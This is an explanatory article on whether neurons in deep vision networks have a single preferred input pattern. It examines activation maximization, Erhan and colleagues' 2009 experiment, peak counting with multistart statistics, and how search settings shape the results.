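# Whether neurons in deep vision networks have a single dominant input pattern

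## Units, image space and what counts as a peak

A deep vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and passes it through several layers of simple calculations. Each layer is made of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and usually puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, called the unit's activation or response. Once training has set the weights, the unit has a definite activation for every possible image.

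Some image must produce a unit's highest response, but there may be more than one such image. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the images that most strongly activated individual units, starting from several random images for each unit. Most searches for the same unit ended in roughly the same pattern. One picture might be enough to describe what a unit detects if its response has a single peak, but it could mislead if the response has many.

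A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, producing a grid of responses called a channel. The word "unit" covers both an ordinary neuron and one channel at one position. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on searching for inputs that produce strong responses, treats a neuron at one position and a whole channel as different targets. The choice of target affects the number of peaks, because a target that combines all positions can score highly with the same pattern in many different places.

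### Image space and the response function

A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 784 numbers fix a point in a 784-dimensional space, called the image space for images of that size. Neighboring points are images whose pixels differ only slightly. Most points are images that look like static, and recognizable pictures occupy a tiny part of the space.

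The norm of an image x, written ‖x‖, is its distance from the all-zero image. It is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so doubling every pixel value doubles the norm.

The response function f gives the unit's activation f(x) for every image x. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, picture it as a landscape over image space, with the activation as the altitude. This landscape has 784 horizontal directions instead of two, so nobody can survey it completely. Researchers have to explore it by walking uphill from a few starting images.

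### Activation maximization and the bound on the image

The standard way of walking uphill is activation maximization, which changes an image step by step so that a chosen unit's activation rises. Erhan and colleagues wrote the goal as

x* = arg max f(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where x* is the best image and ρ is a fixed norm. The search uses gradient ascent. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, which gives the rate at which the response rises as that pixel gets brighter. Each step moves the image a short way along the gradient and then rescales it to the norm ρ:

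x ← x + ε∇f(x), then x ← ρx/‖x‖

Researchers choose the step size ε by trial and error. The calculation resembles network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Erhan and colleagues began each run from a random image whose pixels they drew independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They set ρ to the average norm of the images in their dataset and stopped when the activation no longer rose much. They measured activation as the weighted sum before the final nonlinear function. This choice does not affect the number of peaks for an S-shaped function like the one in their networks, because a function that always increases changes the heights of the peaks but not their positions.

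Without the bound on the norm, there is often no best image. The simplest case is a linear unit with response f(x) = w·x + c, where w is the list of weights, c is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of weights and pixels. If some image makes w·x positive, an image with ten times the contrast makes it ten times larger. Raising the contrast further always increases the response, so it has no peak.

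With the norm fixed, the allowed images form a sphere of radius ρ, and the response becomes

f(x) = ‖w‖ρ cos θ + c

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. This is highest at θ = 0 and falls steadily until θ = 180 degrees. The linear unit therefore has exactly one peak, at x = ρw/‖w‖, which is the pattern of weights itself drawn as an image. Gradient ascent with small steps gets there from every start except the exact opposite point, where the slope along the sphere is zero.

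Deeper units can have the same problem. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if one keeps scaling up any image, a ReLU network eventually behaves like a linear function along that line. A network cut off at a hidden unit is still a ReLU network, so the unit's response can also grow without limit. Hein and colleagues add that real images are bounded, since their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Either limit, the sphere or the range of pixel values, guarantees that a continuous response has a highest value, but more than one image may reach it.

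The question also depends on which limit is placed on the image. When Erhan and colleagues tried to keep the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, they got worse results, so they allowed values that no real image has. Later work often replaces the strict bound with a penalty. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalizes the squared norm of the image and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead uses MACO, which splits an image into waves, holds the strength of each wave constant and adjusts only their alignment.

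These restrictions prevent runaway contrast and also help reduce noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that a search for high activation alone often ends in high-frequency noise that people cannot interpret. But each restriction allows different images or adds a different penalty, so a peak under one may not be a peak under another.

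### Peaks, basins, level sets and ridges

A peak, also called a mode or local maximum, is an image where every small change that keeps the image within the bound lowers the response. A dominant peak is clearly higher than all others.

The basin of a peak is the set of starting images from which a given search procedure reaches that peak. *Feature Visualization* points out that describing the image in other coordinates, for instance as a sum of waves instead of pixels, leaves the peaks in place but can make their basins larger or smaller. Two researchers studying the same unit with different search methods could therefore reach different peaks.

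A level set consists of all images that produce the same response in a unit, like a contour line on a map. In 784 dimensions it is usually a surface of 783 dimensions, or 782 if the norm is fixed. A superlevel set consists of all images that produce at least a given response. A ridge is a path through different images along which the response stays high. A response function is unimodal if it has a single peak, which can be one image or a connected set of images that share the highest response.

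Superlevel sets offer a good way to decide which peaks matter. *ToMATo* (Martineau, Pouzat and Geffray, 2025), a paper on sorting recorded nerve signals, describes a sea that covers the whole landscape and slowly falls. An island appears when the water exposes a new peak. Two islands join when the water drops to the highest pass between them, and the one that appeared later counts as absorbed. A peak's prominence is how far the water falls between its island's appearance and absorption. A small bump on a mountainside has little prominence, even at high altitude.

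Martineau and colleagues also explain why prominence is a better guide than a plain count of peaks. A slight disturbance of the landscape can create many new peaks and break up the basins, but the number of highly prominent peaks stays about the same. Saying that a unit has "twelve peaks" therefore means little without saying roughly how prominent they are.

### Three different claims about a unit

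People who say that a unit has one preferred image may mean that it has only one peak, that one peak is much higher than the rest, or that most searches reach the same peak. A small example shows that one of these claims can be true without the others.

Suppose that images have 784 pixels and norm ρ, and that the response to an image is u² + u, where u is the image's component along a fixed pattern of norm 1 (the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels). The slope with respect to u is 2u + 1, so a search that climbs the response moves toward larger u if it starts above u = −½ and toward smaller u if it starts below.

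- At ρ = 0.5 no allowed image lies below u = −½. There is one peak, and searches reach it.
- At ρ = 1 there are two peaks, with responses of 2 and 0. Random starts that spread evenly over the sphere have values of u that typically lie within about 0.04 of zero. A start below −½ is so improbable that nobody would ever see one. All searches agree, and yet there are two peaks.
- At ρ = 10 the peaks have responses of 110 and 90, so neither towers over the other. About 92% of random starts still reach the higher one.

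Searches can also agree on a peak that isn't dominant. A landscape could have one very tall, thin spike and one low, broad hill. The spike would be dominant, but nearly every search would end on the hill. Agreement between searches is primarily evidence about basins, and inferring the number and height of peaks from it takes further argument.

The example also shows that the number of peaks can depend on the norm. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied units of this general type, whose response combines squares and products of pixels with a linear part. They noted that the best image changes with the norm. The linear part determines the best image when the norm is very small, and the quadratic part determines it when the norm is very large.

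### How two peaks become a ring

Even when the number of peaks is known, it leaves out how deep the dip between them is. To see this, take two perpendicular patterns p and q, each of norm 1, and let u and v be the components of an image along them. The allowed images have norm 1, and the response is

f(x) = u² + bv²

where b is a number that can be varied.

When b = 0, the response depends only on u. It has two peaks of height 1, one at p and the other at −p, the photographic negative of p. Any path between them must pass through an image with u = 0, where the response is zero, so the peaks are completely separate.

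Now raise b to 0.9. There are still exactly two peaks, p and −p, and their height is still 1. But a path can now go through q. The images on this path have u = cos θ and v = sin θ, and their response is

cos² θ + 0.9 sin² θ = 0.9 + 0.1 cos² θ

which never falls below 0.9. No path does better, since every path must cross u = 0, where the response is 0.9v² and v² is at most 1. In terms of the falling sea, there are two islands while the water is above 0.9 and one island from then on.

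At b = 1 the dip disappears. Every image on the circle through p, q, −p and −q has a response of 1, so the two peaks have merged into a ring. Strictly speaking, no image on the ring is a peak, because moving along the ring doesn't lower the response. The response is still unimodal, because the images with the highest response form one connected set. If b rises above 1, there are two separate peaks again, now at q and −q.

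| b | Top images | Peak height | Lowest response on the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p and −p | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | p and −p | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | p and −p | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | the whole ring | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | q and −q | 1.1 | 1 |

The number of peaks stays at two until b reaches 1 and then changes suddenly, while the dip shrinks gradually throughout. Changing b from 0.99 to 1.01 hardly affects the unit's response to any image, but it changes the best picture from p to q, which is completely different.

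Searches from random starts can end in different images without proving that the response has separate peaks. For any b below 1, half of the evenly spread starts finish at p and half at −p, provided that the search runs long enough. When b is close to 1, a search climbs quickly to the neighborhood of the circle and then moves slowly along it, so a rule that ends the search once the response barely rises may stop it almost anywhere on the way. At b = 1, practically every start ends in a different image, even though the response is unimodal.

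Measuring a dip also requires searching for the best path, because the most obvious one can be poor. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) gradually blended two photographs that an image classifier confidently labeled "jackfruit". Partway along, the classifier's error rose sharply. They then adjusted the worst blend by an amount that people can barely notice, and the path through the adjusted image kept the error low. They measured the network's final answer rather than a hidden unit, but the same caution applies to both. If a unit's activation falls along one path, the dip may still be shallow, since a single other path where activation stays high is enough to show that it is.

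Units close to the ring are easy to find. Berkes and Wiskott trained quadratic units on sequences of small patches from natural images. The best image for one of these units was a patch of stripes. Moving 90 degrees across the sphere shifted the stripes by a quarter of a cycle and left 99.6% of the maximum response, so b is very nearly 1. A common model of complex cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex, has b equal to 1 because it adds the squared outputs of two striped filters that differ by the same shift. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) explains that a single run of activation maximization on this model returns one striped patch, as it would for a cell that responds only to stripes in one exact position.

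## The 2009 experiment that found one pattern per unit

Erhan and colleagues published their experiment in June 2009 as a technical report of the Université de Montréal. Deep networks had only become practical to train around 2006, and researchers usually inspected just the first layer, where a unit's weights can be drawn as an image. Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture for any unit, including those in higher layers, where this doesn't work, and they compared three ways of making one. The agreement between repeated searches surprised them, and they called it their main experimental finding.

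### Two networks and two sets of images

The first network was a deep belief network, which is a stack of simpler models called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of input units and a layer of hidden units, and learns which inputs are probable. Erhan and colleagues trained one machine on the images, froze its weights, trained a second machine on the hidden activations of the first, and added a third in the same way. A deep belief network can run in both directions, either computing activations from an image or generating new images.

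The second network was a stacked denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder turns an image into a list of activations and tries to rebuild the image from that list. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, by Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, introduced the denoising version, which receives a damaged copy of the image and has to rebuild the original. Erhan and colleagues damaged their images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random subset of the pixels black or white. They again built three layers, one at a time.

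Both networks learned from two image collections. One had 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which a program made by randomly deforming digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The other had 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from natural photographs, whitened so that coarse and fine detail had about equal strength.

The digit networks in the published pictures learned without labels. The researchers used labels only to choose settings such as the number of units per layer. No unit was trained to recognize a specific class, such as "4" or "9", unlike the output units of the image classifiers in much later work.

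### Nine searches per unit

For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues ran the gradient ascent described above from nine random starts and kept the image that activated the unit most. The same step size worked for all units in a layer.

They reported that "most random initializations yield roughly the same prominent input pattern". The highest activations the searches reached were also close to each other, although the paper does not include the values. This surprised them because a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input, and such a function can have many peaks. They had planned for the possibility that the searches would end in several patterns, in which case one could average them, keep the best or display them all.

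They interpreted the result cautiously, writing that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the response functions tend to be more unimodal than expected, at least for networks that learn from digits or small natural patches. The paper's introduction is slightly bolder, describing the response as apparently unimodal, or at least as having a maximum that the search finds consistently "for all the random initializations tested". The paper gives no count that would show whether the search found the same maximum from all the initializations or only from most of them.

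The published evidence is also fairly limited. For each set of images, Erhan and colleagues show how the nine solutions varied in four examples, all from the third layer of the autoencoder. The other pictures cover 36 units per layer for digits and 144 for natural patches, but they include only the best image for each unit, so a reader can't tell from them whether the nine searches agreed.

The nine random starting images were fairly similar to one another, because their pixels all lie between 0 and 1, which gives every image a large amount of uniform gray. The average product of two independent pixels is 1/4, and the average square of a pixel is 1/3. The cosine of the angle between two starting images is therefore about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, which puts them about 41 degrees apart. Two directions drawn uniformly at random from the whole sphere would be close to 90 degrees apart.

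This could hide a peak. For example, the earlier response u² has equally high peaks at p and −p. If p is a bright blob, every start has a positive u, so every search climbs to p and none reaches −p.

The patterns became more complicated in higher layers. Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like pseudo-digits. For natural patches, second-layer units in the deep belief network preferred stripes, while the autoencoder had units that detected corners. Erhan and colleagues thought that some units resembled complex cells. If so, searches for those units should agree less, since the standard model of a complex cell responds equally well however its preferred stripes are shifted. They don't report how the nine results compared for these units, but Erhan's later *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* describes tools for picturing such invariances.

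### Whether each pattern was specific to its unit

Agreement between searches would be much less interesting if every unit led to the same picture, such as a high-contrast blot that excites the whole layer. To check this, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's best pattern to the network and recorded every unit's response. They put the results in a grid with one row per pattern and one column per unit. The values were strong along the diagonal, which shows each unit's response to its own pattern, and this suggested that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units.

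They normalized the grid to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns. The grid therefore gives a good idea of which patterns a unit prefers, but not of how selective the unit is overall. It also contains only the patterns that the searches found, so it would not reveal a completely different image that excited a unit just as strongly.

Some patterns found in later image classifiers are less specific to one unit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing a classifier's output for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates its output for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike. Sometimes the image activates the other unit more strongly than the target.

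### Generating images instead of searching for them

A deep belief network can generate images, which allowed a second kind of test. Erhan and colleagues fixed one hidden unit at 1 and repeatedly drew random values for the other units in its layer and for the layer below. Every 100 rounds, they passed the result down through the network to get an image. These samples show what kinds of images the network generates when that unit is active.

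For natural patches, all of a unit's samples showed the same pattern. For digits, each unit seemed to have one or two modes, or clusters of similar samples. The average of a unit's samples looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other.

Two clusters of samples do not imply that the response has two peaks. Activation maximization looks for the image x that gives the highest probability that the unit is on, p(on | x). Sampling draws images from p(x | on), the distribution of images given that the unit is on. Bayes' rule connects the two:

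p(x | on) = p(on | x) p(x) / p(on)

The additional factor p(x) is the probability of the image itself, so sampling favors common images. Suppose a unit detects a stroke that 4s and 9s share. The stroke alone turns the unit on with probability 0.9, and a complete 4 or 9 does so with probability 0.6. If the stroke alone is a thousand times rarer than a particular 4, that 4 will appear in the samples about 670 times as often as the stroke alone. The samples will form a cluster of 4s and a cluster of 9s, even if the unit's response has only one peak, at the stroke.

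This example uses invented numbers, but it fits what Erhan and colleagues observed. Their samples looked like training examples, whereas the images from activation maximization looked more like parts of images. They also showed that the two methods should give very similar results if the samples cluster tightly enough around one image.

Sampling may also miss some clusters, so "one or two" may be an underestimate. Erhan and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to obtain samples that cover all the modes of such a model. The paper never shows both tests on the same unit. The printed samples come from second-layer units of the deep belief network, while the printed comparisons of nine searches come from third-layer units of the autoencoder.

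Their third method was a simpler one that another group had published in 2008. It adds up the weight patterns of the first-layer units that have the strongest connections to a second-layer unit. Erhan and colleagues used the 100 strongest, a number they chose subjectively. The method ignores the nonlinear functions between layers, but they pointed out that it is related to activation maximization. The gradient for a second-layer unit is

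∇f(x) = Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ

where wₖ is the weight pattern of first-layer unit k, sₖ is that unit's activation (between 0 and 1), and vₖ is the strength of its connection to the second-layer unit. If all the first-layer activations stay near the middle of their range, every factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) is close to 1/4. The gradient then points in nearly the same direction for every image.

Erhan and colleagues used this formula only to compare the methods, but it may also explain why searches agree. A unit whose gradient hardly changes direction behaves much like a linear unit, which has exactly one peak. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the sum of weight patterns seemed to capture only parts of the features that activation maximization found. However, some of the difference could come from using only 100 first-layer units.

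### The failure on larger patches

The agreement disappeared when Erhan and colleagues used natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12. The searches no longer converged to a single answer. Sampling also stopped working, because the samples had many modes and their average was no longer meaningful.

The number of pixels can't be the only reason. A 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixels, more than the 144 in a small patch but only about half the 784 in a digit image, and searches on the digit networks did agree. Erhan and colleagues blamed the complexity of the images. Digits and tiny patches are relatively simple to model, and they thought this could be why their methods had worked. They wrote that it is perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple representation of a higher-layer unit as images become larger.

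This is plausible, but they did not test it. A new patch size requires a new network, so the weights changed along with the size and complexity of the images. If searches had agreed in a network trained on digits shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels, the complexity of natural images would be a more convincing explanation.

It is also unclear whether the searches found separate peaks, ended at different points on one ridge or stopped too early. Erhan and colleagues describe the problem in a few sentences, without pictures or activation values.

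They still expected their techniques to work on large images in convolutional networks, which researchers were starting to combine with this kind of training. They also reported similar observations for networks trained further with labels, where "convergence occurs". That phrase could mean that different searches agreed, or only that each search settled on some image.

### What the experiment left unmeasured

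Erhan and colleagues compared the images qualitatively and did not give a numerical criterion for "roughly the same" pattern, which is the most important omission. They could have measured the angle between each final image and the best one, then counted how many of the nine were within, say, 10 degrees. Without such a measure, it is hard to know whether they would have treated two slightly shifted stripe patterns as the same. This matters a lot because a series of such shifts could form a ridge.

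They also don't say how many units they examined or how often one of the nine searches ended at a different pattern. Even if all nine always agreed, a unit could have other peaks that nine starts are unlikely to find.

Publishing the activations would have helped somewhat. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) reports how much they varied for a different search method, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the inputs of an image generator. Across ten random initializations, the standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10% of the activation itself. But different images can produce similar activations, as the equally high peaks at p and −p show.

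### How later papers described the finding

The search method spread more widely than the finding about random starts. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) used the method to visualize a unit that responds to faces, but warned that such a search can get stuck at a local optimum. It also examined the 48 test images that activated the unit most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) adopted the 2009 formulation almost word for word, including the caution that gradient ascent looks for a local maximum.

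Some later accounts assumed a single pattern. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) credit Erhan and colleagues with the basic algorithm and say it ends at a specific image, which they call the neuron's preferred input. Their description doesn't mention that a different starting point might lead to a different image.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the method in nearly the opposite way, saying that it "requires a careful initialization". This is hard to reconcile with the results on digits and small patches, where starting from random noise was good enough. It would fit the failure on larger patches better, but the passage doesn't mention that failure.

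Other authors repeated the finding. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, wrote that different random starts "usually yielded the same final visualization". This was now a practical problem, because they wanted to show the several kinds of image that can activate one unit. Their 2019 survey also describes it as an obstacle to finding diverse images that random starts tend to reach similar results.

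Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, used the stronger wording from the 2009 introduction, that researchers could find the maximum "reliably and consistently" from different random images. Like the two summaries by Nguyen and colleagues, theirs leaves out the 20 by 20 patches. They contrast the early success with the difficulties of modern networks, which are deeper, take larger images and use ReLUs, and they attribute the difficulties they study to ReLUs and a close variant. The omission matters for this argument because Erhan and colleagues had already seen searches disagree in 2009, in networks without ReLUs.

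## What agreement between random starts shows

Agreement between searches is mainly evidence about the size of a peak's basin, the set of starting points from which a search reaches that peak. Even a tall peak can have a small basin, and the chance that every search misses it depends on the basin's size and the number of starts.

Suppose that a share p of all random starts lies in the basin of a certain peak. Each start misses the peak with probability 1 − p, so n independent starts all miss it with probability

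(1 − p)ⁿ

If each random start has a 10% chance of finding the peak, nine starts will all miss it 39% of the time, and it takes 29 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each start has a 1% chance, it takes 299.

If the main basin held 72% of the starts, nine searches would all end there only about 5% of the time. Nine matching results are therefore good evidence that the other basins together hold less than about 28% of the starts, though that share could be one large basin or thousands of tiny ones.

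### Estimating the number of peaks

The same problem comes up in other kinds of optimization, where people often run a local search from many random points and have to decide when to stop. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* estimates how many solutions these searches have missed. The searches look for a function's lowest points instead of its highest, but the statistics are the same.

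Their method needs an assumption about what one believes before the first search. They treat every number of peaks as equally probable. For a given number of peaks, they also treat every way of dividing the starts among the basins as equally probable. Bayes' rule then updates these beliefs. If n searches have found w different peaks, the results are:

- expected number of peaks: w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)
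- probability that the searches have found every peak: the product of (n − 1 − i) / (n − 1 + i) for i = 1, …, w
- expected share of starts in the basins found so far: (n − w − 1)(n + w) / (n(n − 1))

For nine searches, the formulas give these values:

| Different peaks found | Expected number of peaks | Probability that none is missing | Expected share of starts in known basins |
|---|---|---|---|
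| 1 | 1.33 | 78% | 97% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 47% | 92% |
| 3 | 6 | 21% | 83% |

A single search that reaches a different peak greatly changes the estimated number of peaks. Erhan and colleagues wrote that "most" of their nine starts led to roughly the same pattern. If all nine did, the best estimate is close to one peak. If one reached a different peak, the estimate rises to about three, and the chance that the searches missed at least one peak is slightly above even.

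Boender and Rinnooy Kan suggest stopping when the expected number of peaks rounds to the number already found. Eight searches that all reach the same peak satisfy this rule. A researcher who wants a 95% probability that no peak is missing needs 40.

These estimates depend heavily on the initial assumption, which makes very small basins improbable. With two peaks, for example, it gives only a 2% probability that the smaller basin holds less than 1% of the starts. This may be reasonable for a function of two or three variables, but in image space a basin can easily be that small even if its peak is high.

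### A high peak that nine searches usually miss

The following example is a calculation for an invented unit, not a measurement. The allowed images have norm 1, and the response is

f(x) = u² + 0.2u

where u is the image's component along a fixed pattern of norm 1. There are two peaks. The pattern itself gives a response of 1.2, and its photographic negative gives 0.8. The slope with respect to u is 2u + 0.2, which changes sign at u = −0.1, so a search reaches the lower peak only if it starts below −0.1.

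How often this happens depends on the number of pixels. If one splits an image of norm 1 into components along d perpendicular patterns, the squares of the components add up to 1. They average 1/d, so a typical component is about 1/√d. That is 0.083 for 144 pixels and 0.036 for 784. In the larger space, a start below −0.1 is therefore rare. If the starts spread evenly over the sphere, the results are:

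| Pixels | Starts that reach the lower peak | Chance that nine starts find it |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (12 by 12) | 11.6% | 67% |
| 400 (20 by 20) | 2.3% | 19% |
| 784 (28 by 28) | 0.25% | 2% |

The lower peak is two thirds as high as the other one, and any path between them passes through an image with a response of about zero. Yet with 784 pixels, it would take about 1,200 starts to have a 95% chance of finding the lower peak. Nine searches would agree 98% of the time, and the Bayesian estimate of the probability of a single peak would then be 78%, although there are two.

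This happens because almost all random images are far from both peaks. At a typical start with 784 pixels, u² is about 0.001, while 0.2u is about 0.007. The linear part therefore determines which way the search goes, even though the squared part contributes five times as much to the response at the higher peak. Many real units could have a similar linear part, in which case random starts would mainly reveal its direction.

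In this example, disagreement becomes rarer as the number of pixels grows. Erhan and colleagues instead saw more disagreement when they moved from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 patches, probably because the landscape changed or the searches were poor.

### Starts that lie close together

The percentages above are for starts spread evenly over the sphere, but the starts in the 2009 experiment all lay in a fairly small region around plain gray. Their pixel values were all between 0 and 1, so two starts were typically only about 41 degrees apart. A start was about 30 degrees from a uniformly gray image (the cosine is about (1/2)/√(1/3) = 0.87).

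Suppose the bright and dark parts of the unit's pattern balance, so that its pixels add up to zero. The gray part of a start then contributes nothing to u, and the typical size of u is half what it was before. With 144 pixels, 0.8% of starts reach the lower peak instead of 11.6%, and the chance that at least one of nine starts reaches it falls from 67% to 7%. With 784 pixels, almost no starts reach it.

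The result is worse if the pattern is slightly dark overall. If the cosine between the pattern and plain gray is −0.2, a typical start has a u of −0.2 × 0.87 = −0.17, which is below −0.1. About 96% of starts with 144 pixels then climb to the lower peak, as do practically all starts with 784. Nine searches would agree almost perfectly on a picture that is the negative of the image the unit prefers.

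An easy way to avoid this is to subtract 1/2 from every pixel before setting the norm, which would spread the starts almost evenly. Boender and Rinnooy Kan assume that starts are uniform over the whole search region. Their formulas also work for starts drawn from another fixed distribution, but the shares are then shares of those starts, and the estimate leaves out any peaks those starts can't reach.

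### False variety from poor searches

Searches can also disagree when there is only one important peak, because some of them stop before reaching it. Linse and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in networks with ReLUs. They constructed simple responses for which the best image is obviously all white (every pixel at 1, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white), but gradient ascent still fails to find it.

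In the simplest case, the response is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels. A pixel below zero adds nothing to the response and has zero gradient, so the search never changes it. Each random start has a different set of these dark pixels, so each search ends in a different image. But there is no second peak, because the dark pixels in any of these images can be brightened until the whole image is white without the response ever falling.

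Another problem is that the search can be slow. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. If the slope is 0.01, a dark pixel in the example brightens a hundred times more slowly than a light one. The search would eventually reach the white image, but stopping it early gives a pattern that depends on the start. Linse and colleagues call this a "race of patterns" and expect it to be worse in deep networks, where the signal passes through many leaky ReLUs.

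Leaky ReLUs can also create true local maxima. Take an image with a single pixel x and the response

f(x) = L(x) + L(−0.2x)

where L is a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1. A white pixel gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, a black pixel gives −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and a gray pixel with x = 0 gives 0. Gradient ascent turns the pixel white if it starts above zero and black if it starts below.

The number of peaks can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. If the response is the sum of f over 784 pixels, every combination of black and white pixels is a peak, so there are about 10²³⁶ peaks. Gradient ascent from an image with equal numbers of light and dark pixels ends at a response of about 423, while the white image reaches 768. Two random starts would almost never end at the same peak. However, turning one black pixel white lowers the response by only 0.1 before it rises again, so every peak except the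 white image has a prominence of 0.1. The white image is therefore the only prominent peak, but gradient ascent from a random start would almost never reach it.

### Searching with a different gradient

To get past these obstacles, Linse and colleagues developed ProxyGrad, which computes the activations with the original network but calculates the gradient as if the ReLUs were leaky. The gradient can then flow back through ReLUs that are switched off. The search no longer follows the true gradient, but its objective is still to increase the original network's response.

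They tested the method on the output units of ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs. The searches began from noise on a gray background. Some of them also blurred and slightly rotated the image after each step. The average activations were roughly as follows:

| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
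| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

Ordinary searches clearly stop short of the highest responses, even after 500 steps, but the reason is less clear. Linse and colleagues credit ProxyGrad's advantage to fewer local maxima and more equal speeds, but the activations can't distinguish between the two. Without blur and rotation, the advantage shrinks from 25% after 10 steps to 10% after 500, as expected if ProxyGrad were mostly faster. With blur and rotation, it stays at about 30%, which fits better with ordinary searches getting stuck.

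These averages also don't show whether different starts for the same class led to more similar images. And ProxyGrad can introduce patterns of its own. When the researchers set the slope much too high, the image for the class "poncho" filled with something like animal faces, and other classes unrelated to animals gave similar results. They suspect that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the gradient.

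### Step size, blur, jitter and image generators

Even a search that works well finds different peaks depending on its settings, such as step size. A large step can carry the image out of a small basin, while very small steps may not get far before the search stops.

The effect of the search settings seems to depend on the network. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, ran searches for 26 classes on standard photograph classifiers, varying the step size, the strength of a term that shrinks pixel values, and several methods of reducing noise. The pictures stayed broadly stable and were easy to recognize. For a network he had trained on chest X-rays, however, the pictures changed greatly with the settings and were hard to interpret. This suggests that, at least for such networks, agreement between random starts under one choice of settings is not enough to show that a single pattern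 dominates.

Blurring the image at every step has a different effect from changing the step size, because it moves the end point. Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

x ← r(x) + ε∇f(x)

where r(x) is a slightly blurred copy of the image. The search comes to rest when the gradient step exactly restores what the blur removes, so that ε∇f(x) = x − r(x). The gradient is then usually not zero, so the final image is not a peak of the unit's own response. A researcher who wants to know where the nearest peak is should switch off the blur and let the search continue.

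According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring the gradient instead of the image is equivalent to a change of coordinates. It can therefore change which activation peak a random start reaches, but it doesn't move the peaks themselves.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. The search then climbs the unit's average response over many shifts, which favors patterns that still excite the unit when they move. For example, suppose a linear unit prefers stripes and the image shifts by −1, 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a one-pixel shift removes the response completely, and the average falls to a third of the unshifted response. If they repeat every 20 pixels, the average is still 97%. For a unit with a peak of height 1 at the fine stripes and another of height 0.6 at the coarse ones, jitter lowers the scores to 0.33 and 0.58,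 so the lower peak appears to be the higher one.

Jitter is still useful because a pattern that stops activating the neuron after a one-pixel shift is often just noise. But when all searches with jitter agree, their agreement is evidence only about patterns that tolerate small shifts.

Image generators restrict the search much more. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a 227-by-227-pixel color image, which consists of about 155,000 numbers. The search changes only the 4,096 numbers, so it can reach only images the generator can produce. If one of a unit's peaks lies outside this set, no number of random starts will find it.

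The generator also affects how varied the images look. With the version above, the images for a unit had limited diversity and resembled the nine real photographs that activated it most. A later version added a learned preference for realistic images and a little noise at every step, which produced more diverse images. The units' responses had not changed, so the diversity of the images does not directly measure how many peaks those responses have.

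### Recent tests with repeated searches

Searches can give different results even when they start from the same image. Carloni ran six searches for each class from the same noise image, with the same settings and fixed random seeds, and the six pictures were similar but not identical. He sees this variation as a useful way to explore what a unit responds to. But it makes counting peaks harder, because some of the variety between random starts may have nothing to do with the starts. A good experiment would use the same similarity measure to compare the variation between runs from one start with the variation between runs from different starts.

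Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the effect of the start more thoroughly with XDream, the genetic algorithm mentioned earlier. They used ten random starts, each a population of 20 random codes for an image generator. The final activations varied by less than 10% across starts, but the images differed in their pixels.

They then replaced the random codes with codes for real photographs. For each unit, they ranked more than 1.4 million photographs and started from the best 20, the middle 20 or the worst 20. In an early layer, the choice made no clear difference. In later layers, the best photographs led to higher final activations, while the middle and worst ones did about as well as random codes.

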